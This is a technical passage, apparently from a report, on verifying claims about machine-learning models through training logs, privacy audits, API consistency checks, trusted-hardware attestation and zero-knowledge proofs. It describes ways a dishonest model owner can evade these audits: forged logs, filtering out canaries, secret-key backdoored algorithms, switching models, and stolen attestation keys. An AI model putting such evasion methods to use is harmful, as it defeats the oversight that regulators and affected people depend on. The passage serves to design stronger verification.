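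If training takes $E$ passes of $S$ steps each, and the verifier checks $Q$ intervals of $k$ steps per pass, the verifier repeats $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ of the $E \cdot S$ steps. One of the image classifiers in the paper took 200 passes of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. With weights saved every 10 steps and one interval checked per pass, the verifier would repeat 2,000 steps, or 2.6% of the work, and the prover would have to store 7,800 copies of the weights. Saving them once per pass would cut this to 200 copies, but each interval would then be a whole pass, so the verifier would repeat the entire training.

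Confidentiality is a bigger problem for the lender. The verifier needs the actual records for every step that it repeats, and it draws on different records each time. Jia and colleagues give the probability that a particular record comes up at least once as

$$1-\left(1-\frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

In the example this is 99.4%. The verifier repeats 2.6% of the steps and sees almost the whole dataset.

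The comparison also has to allow for hardware noise. Graphics processors do not round identically from one run to the next, and the differences accumulate. When Jia and colleagues repeated single training steps, the discrepancy was about 0.1% of the typical distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated a whole run with the same starting weights and data order, the new model was about 95% as far from the original as an independently trained one would be. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training and accept small deviations.

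Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training honestly. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training in scientific research, later work showed that an adversary can construct logs that pass with less computation. Passing the check therefore does not prove that the training took place as described, though failing it is good evidence that something is wrong with the log. The check is weak partly because the rule for choosing intervals is public, so a forger can work out in advance which ones the verifier will check.

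In newer schemes, the prover commits to the log before anyone selects the steps to check. In *SciCheck*, a scientist uses a single hash to commit to all the weights saved during one pass, then keeps only the segments drawn for checking, which limits storage to one pass.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids storing most of the weights. After every update, the system records short fingerprints of the weights, the training data and the optimiser's internal state, and links each record to the previous one with a signed hash chain. During training, a checking program on the trainer's machine repeats about 1% of updates, chosen at random. The verifier later reads the resulting certificate without having to repeat the training steps. On a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

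If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 forged updates will be checked, but a single forged update has a 99% chance of escaping. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system almost always caught substitutions, additions and omissions of data on the scale that effective poisoning attacks need. The checks therefore offer reassurance that the lender didn't use a large undeclared dataset, but much less that it didn't add one extra file.

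Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model of 100 million parameters without changing its fingerprint, but every meaningful change they produced was detectable. The checking program is probably the weak point, because it runs on a machine the trainer controls. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot copy, modify or imitate the program once it is obfuscated. The security proofs instead assume a cryptographically secure link, which would be slower. The verifier also needs the initial training state and at least the final weights, so the scheme suits open models better than a lender's secret one.

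### Measuring what a model leaks

A privacy audit tests privacy directly by attacking the model, unlike a log or a classifier run on the model's weights. The usual attack is membership inference, in which the auditor tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

The definition of differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work. Let $D$ be a dataset with Ms Jones's file and $D'$ the same dataset without it, and let $S$ be the set of models for which the attack answers "she was in the data". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that answer when her file was included, $\Pr[M(D)\in S]$. The false positive rate (FPR) is its probability when the file was left out, $\Pr[M(D')\in S]$. Substituting both into the definition gives

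$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose the attack correctly identifies 20% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members, and $\delta$ is close to zero. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. A lender that promised $\varepsilon = 1$ has broken its promise, even though the attack misses four out of five members. The result is consistent with a promise of $\varepsilon = 4$ but does not prove it, because a better attack might refute it.

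The auditor has to estimate both rates by training the model many times, with and without the file. If it trains 1,000 models each way and counts 200 correct detections and 10 false alarms, it can be 95% confident both that the TPR is at least 0.176 and that the FPR is at most 0.018. The bound on $\varepsilon$ then falls from 3.0 to about 2.3. Few companies will train their model 2,000 times for an auditor, and even with a flawless attack, the auditor could not demonstrate an $\varepsilon$ above about 5.6 from that many models in this way, because it can never be sure that the FPR is exactly zero.

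### Auditing in a single training run

Steinke and colleagues avoided this by testing many records at once. The auditor prepares $m$ test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After a single training run, the auditor scores each canary, for instance by how well the model fits it, then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out. The auditor makes no guess about those in between.

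If training satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, each guess is right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, this limit is about 73%. If the trainer's claim is true, an auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should get at most about 731 right on average, and has less than a 5% chance of getting more than 770 right. An auditor who gets 800 right can reject the claim and report with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.16. A small $\delta$ adds a small correction to these figures. The paper's main theoretical contribution is the proof that the canaries can stand in for separate training runs.

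Steinke and colleagues applied the method to DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, which limits each record's influence on each step and then adds random noise. For an image classifier with a proven $\varepsilon$ of at most 4, they found a lower bound of 1.8. They had white-box access, meaning they saw the intermediate weights as well as the finished model.

The gap between 1.8 and 4 matters because it could let a bug go undetected. Several later papers have narrowed it. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) kept the same procedure but used a stronger attack, which raised the lower bound by up to a factor of three.

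*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses each canary's full score, whereas earlier methods reduce it to a yes-or-no guess. To compute the score, the auditor measures how far each noisy update points in the direction of the canary and adds up these measurements over the whole run. A sum of so many noisy terms closely follows a bell curve, so the scores of included canaries form one curve and those of omitted canaries another. The auditor estimates the mean and spread of both curves and calculates $\varepsilon$ from how much they overlap.

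They also planted three errors in DP-SGD, modelled on real mistakes, and compared their audit with the original and with a 2025 method by Mahloujifar and colleagues. In each case the trainer claims $\varepsilon = 8$, so an audit detects the error if its lower bound exceeds 8.

| Implementation | True $\varepsilon$ | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
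| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual influence limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Records sampled twice as often as declared | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The original audit missed all three errors, including one that nearly tripled $\varepsilon$, while the new one caught them all. But the new audit needs white-box access to every noisy update, and its confidence level holds only if the scores follow bell curves. The planted errors changed the position and spread of the curves but not their shape. A trainer that deliberately departed from the algorithm might change the shape too.

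### Why a low audit result proves little

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) showed that some failures are nearly undetectable by any one-run audit based on guessing, even with the best possible canaries and attack. It gives examples of simple algorithms that have no privacy protection but look safe in such an audit.

One such algorithm picks a random record from the dataset and publishes it. This fully exposes one person's record, but the auditor learns nothing about the other canaries and has to guess. Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, the best auditor guesses correctly only 50.5% of the time on average, because the single run it observes almost always publishes nothing. The last algorithm takes records that are each a single bit and publishes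 only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knew every other record could work out the missing one exactly, and differential privacy is supposed to protect against such a person. The auditor does not know the other coin flips, so it can do no better than chance.

Keinan and colleagues call this last problem interference and consider it the most important of the three for DP-SGD, where every update mixes the effects of many records. Repeated training on one well-chosen pair of datasets avoids this limitation and can approach the true $\varepsilon$ given enough runs.

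Canaries also depend on the trainer's cooperation. If a regulator supplies invented loan files, a lender that can recognise them can leave them out of training. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a data-filtering defence on an image classifier whose training data included 500 deliberately mislabelled canaries. The filter removed about 75% of them, and the lower bound from a one-run audit dropped substantially. The filter was a genuine defence in that experiment, but a dishonest lender could use one just to pass the audit, with no benefit to real customers with ordinary files.

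Audits can also overestimate privacy loss. An attack counts a record as included in the training data if its score passes a threshold, and auditors often try several thresholds and report the highest lower bound. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, point out that this makes the stated confidence level wrong, because the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. Reanalysing earlier audits, they found that the reported lower bounds exceeded the proven upper bounds up to four times as often as the confidence level allowed. Valid lower bounds were 5% to 93% smaller than those reported.

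An audit like this could wrongly find that an honest lender broke its promise. To guard against this, the auditor can fix the threshold in advance, choose it on one half of the results and compute the bound on the other half, or correct for the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, the simplest correction is to compute each bound at 99.75% confidence to get 95% overall. One-run audits need the same precautions when the auditor tries different numbers of guesses.

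### The limit on black-box privacy audits

An audit cannot prove privacy if the trainer is willing to cheat, even with better attacks and better statistics. Bell and colleagues proved that for every differentially private training algorithm, there is another that violates the privacy guarantee arbitrarily badly but that no feasible series of queries can distinguish from the first. The second algorithm can reveal the training data to anyone who holds a secret key, while behaving just like the private one for everyone else.

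The theorem applies even when a black-box auditor can submit datasets of its choice, have the trainer run its algorithm on them and inspect the resulting models. Bell and colleagues describe the same problem for an auditor that can only query a finished model. The theorem's only assumption is that unforgeable digital signatures exist. Software updates and the signed reports of protected hardware also depend on this, so a lender that relies on such signatures for the rest of its evidence can hardly deny the assumption.

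A model can therefore pass a regulator's audit and still provide no privacy at all, however many queries the regulator makes. The regulator has to check the training process itself, and Bell and colleagues designed a training algorithm for which this check takes less computation than the training. The theorem concerns a trainer that deliberately hides a leak. Audits may still be useful for catching honest mistakes, though the theorem doesn't establish how often they will.

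### When black-box evidence is enough

Queries alone can refute a claim, and they also help when both sides want to find errors. A lender that has written its own version of DP-SGD should audit it before making any promise, and the planted errors show that a good one-run audit can catch serious mistakes with only one training run. A buyer that trusts the developer's honesty but not its programming might reasonably accept the mathematical proof of the algorithm together with such an audit.

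Black-box evidence can even support a positive claim about a parity gap, because the gap depends only on the model's decisions. If the regulator sends a random sample of applications that the lender cannot distinguish from real ones, the measured gap is a reliable estimate, within sampling error, for the model that processed them. The test does not show whether customers get that same model.

### Testing whether an API serves the audited model

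If the regulator has a copy of the audited model and the lender makes its decisions through an online interface (API), the regulator can send new applications to the API and compare the answers with those of its copy. Duddu and colleagues use a similar check in their hybrid scheme, where the verifier sends the same inputs to the prover's model and the one the two servers trained, and expects the outputs to match.

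If the two models disagree on a share $d$ of applicants, the probability that $n$ random queries reveal no disagreement is

$$(1-d)^n$$

With 300 queries, the regulator has a 95% chance of detecting that two models decide 1% of cases differently. If 3,000 queries produce identical decisions, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence that the models decide differently for at most about 0.1% of applicants.

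A disagreement rate of 0.1% across all decisions may still be too high for a small group. If group *b* makes up 5% of applicants and all the disagreements fall within it, they affect 2% of that group's decisions, and the parity gap could be off by 0.02. If 3,000 queries from each group all return matching answers, the gap differs from the audited one by at most about 0.002, with at least 90% confidence.

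Comparing scores takes fewer queries than comparing decisions, because retraining a model slightly changes nearly all its scores, even where the decision stays the same. A handful of queries will usually reveal the change. The regulator has to allow for tiny differences caused by rounding on different hardware.

A model that writes text may answer the same question differently each time. The verifier then has to collect many answers from both models and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution. For example, it could compare how often each model refuses a request. To tell a refusal rate of 20% from one of 25%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 1,100 answers from each model.

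All of this is harder if the lender keeps its weights secret. The lender can deploy a new model that gives the same answers to the original audit queries, so repeating those queries does not help. The regulator could instead send each new application twice, once through the audit channel and once as an apparent customer, but a lender that logs its applications can spot the repeats and answer consistently. To rule this out, the regulator needs evidence that each decision came from the committed weights.

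Even with a copy of the weights, the comparison covers only the kinds of applications that the regulator samples and the period in which it sends them. A model that behaves differently for someone with a secret key would pass, and so would a lender that switched models the day after the test. Sending queries at unpredictable times makes switching riskier for the lender but doesn't help detect behavior that depends on a secret key.

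## Running the measurement inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) comes close to letting a regulator run its own program on the lender's server and be sure that nobody has tampered with it. The program could read the secret weights, compute the parity gap and return only that number, so the regulator would not have to infer anything from queries or logs. A TEE can also show which weights produced a particular decision.

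### One measurement from start to finish

Suppose the lender wants to prove its model's approval gap on an agreed test set. It uses Laminator, a framework Duddu and colleagues built to run measurements in SGX enclaves, which are protected areas of memory.

The measuring program is an ordinary Python script that uses PyTorch, a machine learning library. A tool called Gramine lets the script run in an enclave. Gramine first lists every file the program needs, including the script and PyTorch, with a hash of each. As the enclave loads, the processor hashes the enclave's starting memory, which includes this list. The resulting value identifies the program and changes if even one line of the script or PyTorch changes.

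The program then reads the model and the test set from a disk that the lender controls. Laminator reads each file into enclave memory only once, hashes it as it loads and calculates the gap from that copy. If it opened the file again for the calculation, the lender could swap the file after it was hashed. The program writes a short text stating that the model with hash H has a gap of 0.04 on the dataset with hash T. It puts a hash of this text into a field that SGX reserves for the program in the processor's report, and the machine signs the report. The signature covers both the result and the identity of the program that produced it.

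The regulator receives the text and the signed report. For PAL\*M, their later framework for language models, Chantasantitam and colleagues set out the verifier's checks in this order:

1. The signature is valid under a certificate from the chip maker.
2. The report contains the expected challenge, a value that shows it is not a copy of an old report.
3. The hashes of the program and the firmware match reference values. If the program used a graphics processor (GPU), the GPU's own signed report has to match too.
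4. The hash of the result matches the result that came with the report.
5. The hashes of the inputs match the model and dataset in the claim.

If a regulator skipped the third check, the lender could fool it by writing a program that always outputs 0.01 and getting a valid signature for that output. Laminator's verifier also keeps a list of what each approved program may be used to prove, so it rejects evidence about fairness from a program approved only for measuring accuracy.

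Choosing the challenge is simple when the regulator itself requests the measurement. If other verifiers will use the evidence later, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp. Neither choice stops a lender from repeating a measurement that varies from run to run and submitting the best result. For answers from a language model, they suggest using challenges that expire or accepting evidence only for whole conversations, which makes selective reporting harder.

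### What each signature covers

Laminator uses separate enclaves for four jobs, and each produces its own kind of signed statement.

| Enclave | Inputs | Signed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training set | The dataset with hash K has this distribution, such as 48% women |
| Training | Training set, model design, settings | This training procedure, run on dataset K, produced the model with hash H |
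| Metrics | Model, test set | Model H has this accuracy, parity gap or robust accuracy on dataset T |
| Inference | Model, one input | Model H gave this output for this input |

The training statement avoids the main weakness of training logs because the verifier doesn't repeat any steps and so never needs to see the records. For robust accuracy, the enclave generates the altered inputs and hashes them, then measures accuracy on them. The lender therefore can't substitute easy examples, but the result is still only a test score.

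The inference statement links the audited model to live decisions. If Ms Jones receives a signed statement with her refusal, she can check that the model with hash H processed her application. But the lender can make decisions outside the enclave, so the statement is useful only if someone requires one for every decision.

She also needs to know that the model received her application as she submitted it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses this problem for grant proposals. The design records one hash of the applicant's original file and another of the cleaned-up text that goes into the model. Because the cleaning happens outside the TEE, an auditor would have to repeat it to confirm that the text came from the original file.

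### Costs on small models

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on census records (predicting income), face photographs from the UTKFace dataset (predicting whether someone is under 30) and film reviews from IMDB (predicting whether a review is positive). The table gives results for the smaller of the two models they trained on each dataset. Each cell shows the time the job takes inside SGX without attestation, followed by the time that hashing and signing add.

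| Task | Census | UTKFace | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the distribution by race and sex | 10.0 s + 0.04 s | 54.3 s + 1.1 s | – |
| Train the model | 11.0 s + 0.04 s | 311 min + 1.2 s | 1,804 min + 0.1 s |
| Measure accuracy | 9.7 s + 0.03 s | 11.4 min + 1.2 s | 55 min + 0.1 s |
| Make one prediction | 0.8 ms + 29.7 ms | 229 ms + 90.9 ms | 54 ms + 29.5 ms |

Signing takes roughly 15 to 30 milliseconds regardless of the job, and hashing takes little more than a second even for the largest dataset, 100 MB of face photographs. Both times are trivial compared with training or a full evaluation, but for a single census prediction, attestation takes about 40 times as long as the prediction itself.

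One remedy is to sign a batch of predictions together. Another is for the enclave to create its own signing key when it starts, have the processor attest that key once, and sign each prediction with it. This cuts the added time to 0.9 milliseconds for the census model and 11 milliseconds for the film-review model. The added time for the face model is still 68 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent hashing the 37 MB model file. A service that kept the model in enclave memory could presumably hash it once at the start.

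The low percentages don't include the extra time it takes to run anything in the enclave in the first place. Training the film-review model, which has fewer than a million parameters, took 30 hours without a GPU. That may be acceptable for a credit model that the lender retrains twice a year, but training anything like a modern language model this way would take too long.

### Datasets that do not fit in protected memory

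PAL\*M runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX and uses an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The GPU supplies signed evidence of its firmware and settings, and an encrypted session links the GPU to the virtual machine. The verifier must therefore trust both Intel and NVIDIA, and the program it has to approve now includes an entire operating system.

Large training sets are also hard to measure reliably. The Pile, a collection of text for training language models, takes up more than 800 GB. Training software usually leaves data of this size on disk and fetches records in random order as it needs them. The prover controls the disk, so if the program hashed the dataset in advance, the prover could replace records before training reached them. If the program instead hashed each record on arrival and chained the hashes, the final value would depend on the random order, so it would not match any reference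 value.

PAL\*M solves this with a multiset hash, which comes out the same in any order. The program converts each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together as the records arrive:

$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is the record at position $i$ in the dataset, $\|$ joins the record to its position, the function $h$ converts the pair into a number, and $q$ is a 2048-bit prime. The program has to keep only the running product in protected memory.

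Including the position prevents swaps. Without it, the prover could answer a request for record 7 with record 12 and a later request for record 12 with record 7, and the product would be unchanged. The prover could then control the order in which the model sees its data, which can affect how fair the model is. With the position included, the product contains $h(d_{12}\|7)\cdot h(d_7\|12)$ instead of $h(d_7\|7)\cdot h(d_{12}\|12)$, so the final value is wrong.

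The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For a program that reads only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues propose a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that allows separate checks on individual records with somewhat more overhead. If a trusted body has published an ordinary hash of the dataset, the prover needs an additional attested run, once per dataset, to show that the ordinary hash and the multiset hash belong to the same data. This run took 337.5 seconds on one hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels, so the full collection would take about nine hours.

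### Costs on language models

PAL\*M mostly reports overhead as a percentage of the total running time, which makes large overheads look smaller. The table instead compares each job with the same job run without attestation on the same protected hardware. The last column gives the increase when the program loads the whole dataset into protected memory and hashes it once in the ordinary way.

| Job | Without attestation | With attestation, data on disk | Increase | Increase, data in memory |
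|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure an attribute's distribution in BookCorpus | 332 min | 577 min | 74% | 0.02% |
| Train GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% | 0.01% |
| Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Evaluate Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% | 2.6% |
| Evaluate Llama-3.1-8B on translation | 120.9 min | 121.6 min | 0.5% | 0.4% |

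The multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record in every job. This adds little to GPT-2 training, which spends 43 milliseconds on each record, but it accounts for much of the running time when measuring a distribution, which takes less than 4 milliseconds per record. A version based on elliptic curves nearly halved the hashing time, but its running time depends on the data and could leak information about them, so it suits only public datasets.

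Answering a single prompt with Llama-3.1-8B took 14.5 seconds without attestation and 43.3 seconds with it, an increase of 198%. Nearly all of the extra time went into hashing the 15 GB model. In a session of fifty prompts, the program hashed the model only once, so attestation raised the total time from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13%. A chatbot provider could accept this overhead if its customers were satisfied with one signed record per conversation.

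The limit on protected memory matters less for the mortgage lender, whose few hundred thousand loan files would fit easily. The developer of a very large model has a different problem, because such models train on many machines at once. Each machine could attest its own part of the data, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open how a verifier should combine these reports and handle corrupted machines.

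### Keeping the regulator's test data secret as well

A regulator that wants to reuse its test data has to hide them from the lender, and a TEE can protect both sides' secrets. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for running safety benchmarks when the auditor and the model's owner do not trust each other.

The TEE starts from a public program and creates a new key pair, and the hardware attests the public key. After checking this attestation, the model's owner encrypts its weights for the TEE, and the auditor does the same with its test code and data. Only the TEE can decrypt either package. It runs the test in a sandbox so neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurement. It then releases one aggregate result. The signed result goes into a public log with hashes of the model, code and data. When the model is in use, a TEE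 can give each answer a signed statement linking the prompt, answer, model and audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on an unprotected processor with the same number of cores and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. PAL\*M's results suggest that most of this overhead comes from the lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to perhaps five times with a suitable one.

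Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, although part of the gap may come from a different context length. The protocol can prove that one model is a compressed version of the other, and they treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the uncompressed one. That would be hard to defend for a property with a tight threshold, such as a parity gap of at most 0.05. The audit should use the weights that the prover deploys.

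### Changes after the snapshot

The hashes in a signed report describe the program when it started and the files when the program read them, so they would not reveal a later change to the program's memory. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, gives the examples of loading a malicious model file and corrupting the weights in memory after the system has measured them.

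The malicious file is the greater worry when the prover is dishonest, because the prover supplies the model. Some common model file formats can contain executable code, and researchers have found exploitable bugs in PyTorch and similar libraries. A lender could use such a flaw to take over the approved measuring program and make it report a gap of 0.01, and every hash in the report would still be correct. Accepting weights only as plain numbers removes the most obvious route, but it doesn't protect against bugs elsewhere.

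Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, address this with proof of execution, which earlier researchers developed mainly for microcontrollers. It requires evidence that the requested operation ran and that nothing else altered its output. Their system, EVOLVE, modifies the program during compilation so that nearly every write to memory first goes through a small monitor, as does every jump to a function whose address the program determines only while running. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the hardware hashes it at launch.

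While the program runs, the monitor blocks changes to the recorded input and its own data, and lets only the requested operation write the output. It keeps four flags, which record whether the operation started, whether it finished, whether all memory writes were allowed and whether all jumps were allowed. The signed report includes the input, the output and the flags, and the verifier rejects the result unless all four flags equal 1.

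EVOLVE's tests used pairs of models on the same machine, and each request named the model that should answer it. This setup represents a provider that might send customers to a cheaper model without telling them. On average, a request took 1.07 times as long with EVOLVE for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, with a maximum of 3.73. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for models that write often and compute little in between. The largest absolute increase was under 2 milliseconds, too short for a loan applicant to notice.

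A tree-based credit model is about the right size for EVOLVE. The largest model in the tests was 29 MB, and all the models ran on the main processor without an operating system. EVOLVE cannot yet monitor what a GPU writes, so it does not cover the language models that PAL\*M handles. The formal verification covers the monitor's individual security checks but not the monitor as a whole.

### What the verifier has to trust

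Even if the report is flawless, the regulator still relies on the chip maker to certify only genuine hardware and keep its signing keys safe. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so that each verifier can choose which vendor to trust. This makes forgery harder to get away with but increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one system could expose the weights and the test data.

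The regulator also relies on the firmware that isolates the program. The report identifies the firmware version, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws, but some leaks are harder to fix. In April 2026, Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) to a paper showing that a malicious cloud host could infer data from TDX virtual machines by observing shared resources such as the processor's cache. Intel said developers can prevent this by following its software guidelines. Such a leak could reveal the regulator's secret test data to a lender that hosts the audit, but it would not let the lender forge a parity gap.

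Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether that program is correct. Duddu and colleagues note that a signed record of differentially private training confirms that the prover used the algorithm, but not that the implementation was correct. A TEE would also have signed the results of the faulty DP-SGD versions that Agrawal and colleagues tested. The regulator should therefore either review the measuring code or rely on a reviewer who certifies its hash. Even if the code is correct, the result covers only what the code measures, and Bicakci stresses that attestation cannot show that a decision was good or fair.

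### When the prover owns the machine

Cloud customers were an important audience for TEEs. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that the technology separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Property attestation is more demanding, because the party with a motive to cheat may have the server in its own building.

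In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device between a server's memory and its processor. All of them require physical access to the machine:

- Battering RAM used equipment costing less than $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). It gave the attackers unrestricted read and write access to memory that SGX protects, as Intel (2025) describes.
- WireTap cost up to about $1,000 and extracted the key that SGX uses for attestation, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported.
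- *TEE.fail*, by Jalen Chuang and colleagues, reached newer servers with DDR5 memory. In a statement that The Hacker News (2025) quotes, the researchers report extracting keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With these keys, they could also run AI workloads without protection while defeating NVIDIA's attestation.

Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by maintaining that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to memory encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. Changing this requires new hardware, so a quick fix is unlikely in any case.

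These attacks are a serious threat when the prover owns the machine. Someone who extracts the attestation key from an SGX or TDX server can sign a report about a program that never ran. The lender could then claim any parity gap, training set or privacy setting, and all five of the regulator's checks would succeed. Laminator, PAL\*M and EVOLVE do not defend against this. Laminator relies on the hardware makers to protect its attestation keys, and the threat models of PAL\*M and EVOLVE exclude physical attacks. Using chips from both Intel and AMD would not help much if the lender had physical access to both.

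The regulator can respond by accepting reports only from machines held by someone other than the lender. Sakurai's proposal relies on each chip having a unique identifier. A trusted organisation, such as a data centre operator, signs the identifiers of the machines it guards, and the verifier checks that the identifier behind a report is among them. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere doesn't help the lender, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to an identifier the organisation hasn't signed. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on SGX and TDX. The organisation can also withdraw its signature from a compromised machine without waiting for the chip maker, which restores some of the control over broken hardware that Sadeghi and Stüble asked for in 2004.

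Similar mechanisms already exist. Intel supplies one for owners of SGX and TDX machines, and AMD issues special signing keys to cloud providers. Another approach uses a separate security chip or a virtual version of one. This takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds per report and adds another component that an attacker could target.

All of these require the verifier to trust the organisation that guards the machines. That is reasonable for the mortgage lender, which can rent a server from a cloud company that has little to gain from a false parity gap. The evidence is much less convincing when a cloud company wants to prove something about its own model on its own servers, because it would be vouching for its own custody of them. The verifier would then need an independent party to control access to those machines, or evidence that does not depend on hardware.

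## Proving a computation without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can keep the model on its own servers and the regulator does not have to trust the chips in them. The lender publishes a commitment to its weights, runs the model, and attaches a proof that the committed weights produced the result. This can be expensive, because proving a language model's answer can take hundreds of times as long as computing it.

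### Turning a network into equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, whereas a model's weights are fractions. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use the common conversion, which multiplies every number by a fixed scale $s$ and rounds down:

$$\mathrm{enc}(x) = \lfloor s\,x \rfloor \bmod p$$

With a scaling factor of $s = 1{,}000$, a weight of 0.37 becomes 370 and a weight of −0.25 becomes $p - 250$. The prime $p$ is about 255 bits long, so ordinary values are far too small in magnitude to wrap around.

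Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. The product 0.37 × 0.42 becomes 370 × 420 = 155,400, which represents 0.1554 at a scale of one million. To get back to a scale of 1,000, the prover supplies a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ and proves that

$$155{,}400 = 1{,}000\,q + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 1{,}000$$

The only solution is $q = 155$ and $r = 400$. Without the condition on $r$, the prover could choose $q = 900$ and $r = -744{,}600$, then continue the calculation with 0.9 instead of 0.155.

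### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of matrix products, and checking one is much cheaper than computing it. The simplest method is due to the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the prover claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

We call these matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The verifier picks a random vector, such as $v = (3, 5)$, and multiplies it by $B$ to get (45, 61), then by $A$ to get (167, 379). Multiplying $v$ by $C$ directly also gives (167, 379), so the claim passes the check. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the direct result would have been (167, 384) and the claim would have failed. The check would miss this error only if the second number in $v$ were zero. When the verifier draws the numbers in $v$ at random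 from all $p$ possible values, any wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$.

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while this check takes $3n^2$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the width of the language model Llama-2-7B, the usual way takes about 1,400 times as many multiplications as the check.

However, the verifier needs to see all three matrices, including the one that holds the secret weights. The sum-check protocol avoids this by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about a few values, which the prover can justify from its commitments. Suppose the prover claims that the inputs $x = (1, 2, 3, 4)$ and weights $w = (5, 6, 7, 8)$ have the inner product 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70.

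The prover draws a straight line from each number in the first half of a vector to its counterpart in the second half. For $x$, the lines are $1+2X$ and $2+2X$, which give (1, 2) at $X=0$ and (3, 4) at $X=1$. For $w$, they are $5+2X$ and $6+2X$. The prover multiplies matching lines and sends the sum:

$$g_1(X) = (1+2X)(5+2X) + (2+2X)(6+2X) = 17 + 28X + 8X^2$$

The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 17 + 53 = 70$ and picks a random value for $X$, say 3. At that point the lines give the shorter vectors (7, 8) and (11, 12), and their inner product should be $g_1(3) = 173$. The prover then repeats the procedure on these vectors:

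$$g_2(Y) = (7+Y)(11+Y) = 77 + 18Y + Y^2$$

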